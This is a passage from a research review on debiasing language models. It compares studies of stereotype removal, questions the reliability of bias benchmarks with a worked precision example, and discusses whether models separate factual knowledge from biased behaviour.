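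| Karvonen and Marks | – | Hiring | – | – | Yes |
| Limisiewicz and colleagues | Word meaning | Pronoun choices | Covariance only | – | Other words |
| Veloso and Schütze | Word meaning, names | Stereotyped predictions | – | – | Other benchmarks |
| Shan and Mueller | Names | Stereotyped labels | – | – | Coreference |
| Wang and colleagues | Statistics, laws, religion | Normative questions | – | – | – |

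Only Wang and colleagues asked models for statistics about groups, and they debiased only with prompts. The prompts usually lowered DiffAware scores, but not on questions about which religious group could more reasonably claim asylum from persecution in a given country. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model prompted to be unbiased is more likely to grant asylum to one group than to deny it to both. If so, a model can score higher on a factual question because the answers it avoids have changed, without having gained any knowledge.

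Karvonen and Marks edited openly available models, so a researcher could easily run the most obvious missing experiment, which is to ask those models Wang and colleagues' occupation questions with and without the edit. Orgad and colleagues' experiments also lack a factual test, although a probe for each occupation's share of women could partly substitute for one.

### Can the benchmarks be trusted?

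A result in the table is only as reliable as the benchmark that produced it. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined four benchmarks built from contrasting sentences, including StereoSet. They found that the benchmarks often don't make clear what they measure and rely on unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is. If a sentence pair mixes a stereotype with a fact, or if its sentences differ in more than the group they mention, a change in score after debiasing could have several explanations.

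In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) note that researchers usually tie each dataset to a particular metric, although most datasets work with several. About a third of the papers they reviewed reported only intrinsic measures. They also showed that the make-up of the test data can strongly affect measured bias. They trained a classifier on the occupation biographies and tested it on the original test set and on versions with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The correlation between women's share of an occupation and the gap in precision was 0.71 on the original set, but −0.80 or −0.89 on the balanced versions, depending on the balancing method.

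An invented example shows how the sign can flip. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of female nurses and 80% of male ones, and wrongly labels 2% of other women and 1% of other men as nurses. If $\pi$ is the share of a group who are nurses, precision is

$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\pi+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

where FPR is the rate of wrong labels. If 10% of the women and 1% of the men are nurses, precision is 83% for women and 45% for men. If 5% of each group are nurses, it is 70% for women and 81% for men. The classifier is the same, but the first comparison makes it look more reliable for women and the second for men. True positive rates avoid this problem because they compare only people who really are nurses, and their correlation barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.75. Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets and more than one metric.

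Later benchmarks have taken up some of this advice. Veloso and Schütze report the probabilities of the expected answer, the opposite gender and a third option separately, so readers can see where lost probability went. Wang and colleagues state the value behind each normative set, so users who reject that value can leave the set out. Bhargava and colleagues tested six models, and their score separated 13 of the 15 pairs. Accuracy on BBQ, an older benchmark, separated seven pairs, and all six models scored between 0.91 and 0.95 on it. Bhargava and colleagues concede that telling models apart doesn't prove that a score measures the right thing. Their benchmark also had trouble with word choice and order, which shows that newer benchmarks can have the same kinds of faults as older ones.

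### Knowing and acting in one network

A deeper objection to this procedure is that the matched questions compare one kind of behaviour with another, because answering a factual question is also behaviour. A network does not have a store of facts and a separate part that acts on them, and its hidden states contribute to every answer.

Veloso and Schütze found overlap between circuits for facts and circuits for stereotypes, which gives the objection some support. The type of answer also seemed to matter. Circuits for naming a gender reproduced on average 77.2% of the model's behaviour on tasks with the same type of answer, and 72.9% on tasks that required a pronoun. The difference is small, but it suggests that the network is organised partly by the kind of word it must produce next, which is neither knowledge nor action in the ordinary sense.

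In Shan and Mueller's study, the features that contributed most to the model's labels responded to formal language, technical terms and academic writing, not to explicit mentions of race or gender. They think the model associates such language with particular groups. Removing the features reduced stereotyping, but here too it is unclear whether the model lost a learned generalization about groups or a tendency to use style as a clue.

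Still, the distinction doesn't require knowledge and action to be in separate parts of the network. Shan and Mueller define debiasing as successful if a feature keeps its influence on tasks where the group is relevant and loses it on tasks where the group is irrelevant. "Knowledge" can then mean information that a model can use for many questions in many wordings, and "action" what it does with that information in one kind of task. The difference is then a matter of degree, and a claim that a model "still knows" something depends on which questions the researcher asked.

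Some behaviour does fit the distinction between knowledge and action. For example, debiasing prompts made models reverse correct answers about who works in which job. Zhang and colleagues also found that telling a model correctly whether group membership mattered did not always improve its decision. Evidently, a model can be given the relevant judgement and not act on it. However, Zhang and colleagues left out Wang and colleagues' factual questions because a wrong answer might reflect missing knowledge, so they couldn't compare recognising a fact with applying it.

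Better evidence would come from a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology. If one edit damages factual answers but not decisions, the factual questions may simply be more fragile. If a second edit changes decisions but not factual answers, fragility can't explain both results, and the model must handle the two at least partly differently. Zhang and colleagues' neuron experiment looks like a step towards this. Besides the neurons linked to equal treatment, they switched off neurons linked to recognising differences, which lowered scores by 17.1% in scenarios where groups should be distinguished. Switching off random neurons had much less effect. But they chose the neurons separately for each scenario and switched off each set only in scenarios of its own type, so the experiment doesn't show whether either set could be removed without harming the other ability.
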